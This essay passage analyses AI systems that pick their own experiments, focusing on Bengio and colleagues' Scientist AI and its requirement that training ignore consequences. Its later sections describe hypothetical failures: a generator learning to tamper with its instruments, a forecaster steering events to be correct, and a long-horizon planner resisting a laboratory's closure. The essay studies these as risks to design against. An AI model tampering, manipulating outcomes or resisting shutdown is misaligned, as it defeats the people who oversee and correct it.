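According to one reply to Gwern, agents are useful and developers will build them, but most of their intelligence comes from learning to predict static data. To make a chatbot such as GPT-3.5, developers spend most of the computation on training a very large network to predict existing text, and much less on the further training that makes it a useful assistant. On this view, tools and agents are specialised parts of one system, in which a small agent uses the intelligence gained from prediction.

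Absolute Zero, the self-play system in section six, partly fits this picture because its gains depended heavily on the starting model. But a training stage can use little computation and still contribute something essential, as self-play did for AlphaGo. The balance also changes if developers use more computation for reinforcement learning.

Scientific papers record experiments that people chose because they expected to learn from them, so a network trained on a static set of these papers benefits from other people's information-seeking. That is enough for questions someone has already investigated, but it can't provide the results of experiments nobody has run, which a research system needs most.

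Another reply is to accept that choosing data improves learning but reject the fifth step. Programs range from those that only give advice to those that act with full autonomy, and a program that picks its training examples is still close to the advice end. Designers can let it choose examples or adjust its training settings without giving it any other way to affect anything.

This reply is convincing when the program chooses from a fixed pool. Lowell and colleagues' classifiers, which chose among film reviews, could at worst waste an annotator's time. The reply becomes less convincing as the program's choices widen. A web search sends requests to other people's computers, and a laboratory experiment can use up materials or harm living things. In complicated work, such as managing people or other programs, designers may be unable to specify in advance which choices are harmless.

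### An experiment generator without a goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that would help with research without being an agent. It has a world model, which produces theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An ordinary classifier that learns from the logarithmic score is not goal-directed, but one that artificially gives one class double weight is. Section two left open whether accurate beliefs count as a goal, and under this definition they don't.

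Scientist AI would choose experiments as follows:

1. The world model keeps many competing theories, each weighted by its probability given the data so far.
2. The system invents practice cases. For each one, it draws a possible experiment, a relevant theory and a result that the theory could produce.
3. A neural network learns from these cases to estimate the expected information gain of any experiment.
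4. A second network, the generator, learns to propose experiments, with more informative ones coming up more often.
5. People run or simulate the proposed experiments and add the results to the dataset, and the cycle starts again.

The dugong example from the previous section shows how the third step works. Suppose that the two laws of growth are equally likely, and that a 40-year-old dugong will measure "long" with probability 0.9 under the first law and 0.1 under the second. The overall probability of "long" is then 0.5. Each practice case gets the score

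log₂ [p(result | theory, experiment) / p(result | experiment)]

If the system draws the first law and a long result, the score is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the result is short, the score is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits. Under this law, the long result comes up nine times as often as the short one, so the average is about 0.53 bits. The second law gives the same average, so the expected information gain is about 0.53 bits. For a five-year-old dugong, both laws predict the same length, so every case scores 0.

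The estimator saves computation because the generator doesn't have to work through many combinations of theories and results for each experiment. The generator is needed because there are far too many possible experiments to list and score one by one. Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI as a *guardrail* that checks proposals and blocks dangerous or unethical ones.

This is a research plan, so it shows how the parts could fit together but not how well they would work. The proposed system closely matches Karnofsky's description, since it recommends an experiment and people carry it out. It also has the speed limit Gwern describes.

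### Tampering with the source of information

Bengio and colleagues warn that a system designing real experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information gain. The knowledge-seeking agents in section five, which updated their beliefs perfectly, had no reason to rewrite their own sensor readings. Scientist AI's generator, however, would learn from another network's estimates, which can be wrong. If that network gave high scores to experiments that interfere with the measuring instrument, the generator would learn to propose more of them.

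Under the proposed remedy, designers would bar experiments from including this kind of hacking, and they would have the AI evaluate experiments in a hypothetical world that excludes its own computations. No experiment can alter the AI's code in that world, so a plan to alter it would have no benefit there.

The first part requires someone to define tampering. Cleaning a lens and replacing it with one that distorts the image both change an instrument, so the system needs a rule that permits the first and forbids the second. The second part relies on a hypothetical world that differs from the real one. Bengio and colleagues point out a related danger elsewhere in the paper. If a hypothetical contradicts the training data outright, its probability is zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined and training can't determine them.

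Neither part deals with honest but harmful experiments. A drug trial yields more information if no patient can drop out or take another medicine, so information gain alone would favour confining the patients. The guardrail would have to reject such a trial, using a standard of harm that doesn't come from the search for information.

### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets formal requirements for the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities. The predictor must train on a fixed dataset, without feedback from its own outputs. Its training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning nothing in the process may reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause, or what anyone expects or wants them to cause.

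LawZero, where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, gives an example from football in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A Brazilian player who wants to forecast the World Cup accurately could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. Training that rewarded forecasts for matching later events would also reward this strategy. A predictor that trains only on a fixed record of past matches can't improve its score this way, because it can't change their results.

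The predictor may still answer questions about the effects of publishing its forecasts, since these are ordinary questions about the world. The requirement bans choosing a predictor because of those effects.

Bengio and colleagues state the requirement mathematically using swaps of future outcomes that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. Swapping up and down turns a pull towards +5 into a pull towards −5, so a predictor that is unaffected by the swap can't steer the number to +5 from both sides. It could steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged, an exception that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

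The exception may matter for information-seeking, because a preference for a predictable future doesn't favour up over down either. This swap alone wouldn't reveal that preference, although other swaps might. The informal requirement excludes it more directly, because it forbids developers from choosing between versions based on their accuracy after release.

The 2026 design puts any agency in a *scaffold*, which is outer code that calls the predictor and can search databases or run other programs. The scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. If a learned component decides which tools to use, it should be judged by how much it improves the predictor's fit to its training target, not by what it achieves in the world. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be an agent even though the predictor isn't.

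They argue that seriously harmful predictors are rare at any given level of accuracy, because such a predictor would need many coordinated errors, and that training has no signal that would lead to one. They prove a bound on the probability of ending up with a harmful predictor, but the bound is useful only if both claims hold. They support the claims with informal arguments and haven't yet established them for specific cases.

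### A dataset that the predictor helped to choose

Suppose version 1 of a predictor trains on 10,000 records. It then helps choose 100 experiments, people run them, and version 2 trains on all 10,100 records. Does this still count as training on a fixed dataset without feedback?

Bengio and colleagues partly answer this in the 2026 paper. The observed effects of a predictor's outputs can't enter the training run that produced the predictor, but they may enter a larger dataset for a later run as ordinary records. In the example, version 1 influenced 100 of version 2's records, and version 2 influenced none. Version 1's training ended before anyone collected those records, so it couldn't have rewarded version 1 for influencing them. Each version therefore meets the requirement on its own.

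The paper doesn't analyse a long series of versions, and it leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work. The outcome over a series depends on how developers choose between versions. Suppose they train ten predictors, let each one help choose experiments, and keep the one whose successor is the most accurate. Every run used a fixed dataset, but the developers have selected a predictor for the consequences of its outputs, which the requirement forbids. They wouldn't violate the requirement if they kept the predictor that best fits its original dataset.

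The experiment generator raises a different problem because it learns from the predicted consequences of its own outputs, which are estimates of what will happen if people run the experiments it proposes. The 2025 generator therefore can't be part of the 2026 predictor and would have to belong to the scaffold. Its criterion, information gain, can be explicit, but auditors can't inspect a neural network that approximates this criterion the way they would inspect ordinary code. Moving the generator to the scaffold protects the predictor's training, but the combined system still contains a component trained for the effects of its choices.

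Data can also mislead the next version of a system even when no component has a goal about the world. A predictor trained on the records of Claude's failed attempt in DiscoverPhysics, described in section seven, would probably make the same mistake about the force.

The 2026 argument for accuracy assumes that the data will eventually reveal everything about the world's causes that observation can reveal. The safety argument assumes that nobody selected the data to produce a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues think harmful selection would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they don't analyze deliberate attacks. Controlling a system's training data also influences its later behavior. When earlier versions help choose the data, someone has to recheck both assumptions for every new dataset.

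### When a goal about knowledge becomes a goal about the world

A system has a goal about its own knowledge if its planning or training favours states in which it knows more. It has a goal about the world if its planning or training favours particular states of the world, such as a full warehouse or a well-funded laboratory. Gaining information is a goal about knowledge, but pursuing it can lead to goals about the world.

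The clearest case is a system whose reward depends on the accuracy of its published forecasts. Suppose a program forecasts each morning whether a bakery will sell out. If nobody sees the forecast, the chance is 50%, and the program's best average logarithmic score is −1 bit per day. But if it publishes a forecast of 90%, customers hurry to the shop and the chance rises to 90%. The forecast is now correct, and its average score is −0.47 bits. Training on this score would favour the forecast that starts the rush, although nobody set a busier bakery as a goal. Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that a system maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

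A system that maximises information gain has a different incentive. Once it knows that its forecasts cause rushes, it learns very little from another rush. It benefits from whatever lets it observe more, including better instruments, larger budgets and more time. How strongly this affects its choices depends on how far ahead it plans. In the microscope problem from section four, a rule assigned value to building the tools only if its planning horizon was long enough to include the microscope's result.

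The same foresight gives a system reasons to want other things that teach it nothing directly. If people might close the laboratory before the microscope is ready, keeping the laboratory open raises the expected information gain. A planner that looks far enough ahead to build the microscope may also resist closure if it can.

The strongest form of Gwern's position is that ambitious research requires long plans and new tools, so the foresight that makes a system good at research also gives it preferences about money, equipment and human interference. Competition also pushes developers to let the system act without waiting for approval, because doing so gets results sooner.

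Choosing data doesn't by itself require long plans or the power to carry them out. A program can evaluate one experiment at a time, receive no credit for anything that happens after the result, and pass its recommendation to a person. Protecting the laboratory would not raise the program's score, because later experiments don't count toward it. To be dangerous, a system must both receive credit for distant results and be able to influence them, and designers can withhold either the credit or the ability.

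A program that scores experiments one at a time, without a long-term goal, would recommend the weak stain test in the microscope problem and never suggest building the lens. The scientist would have to see that a microscope was worth building, in which case the long-term goal is hers, or write a planner to answer her question, which puts the goal in explicit code, as the 2026 design requires. The more often research depends on plans like this, the more of the thinking the program leaves to someone or something that has a goal.
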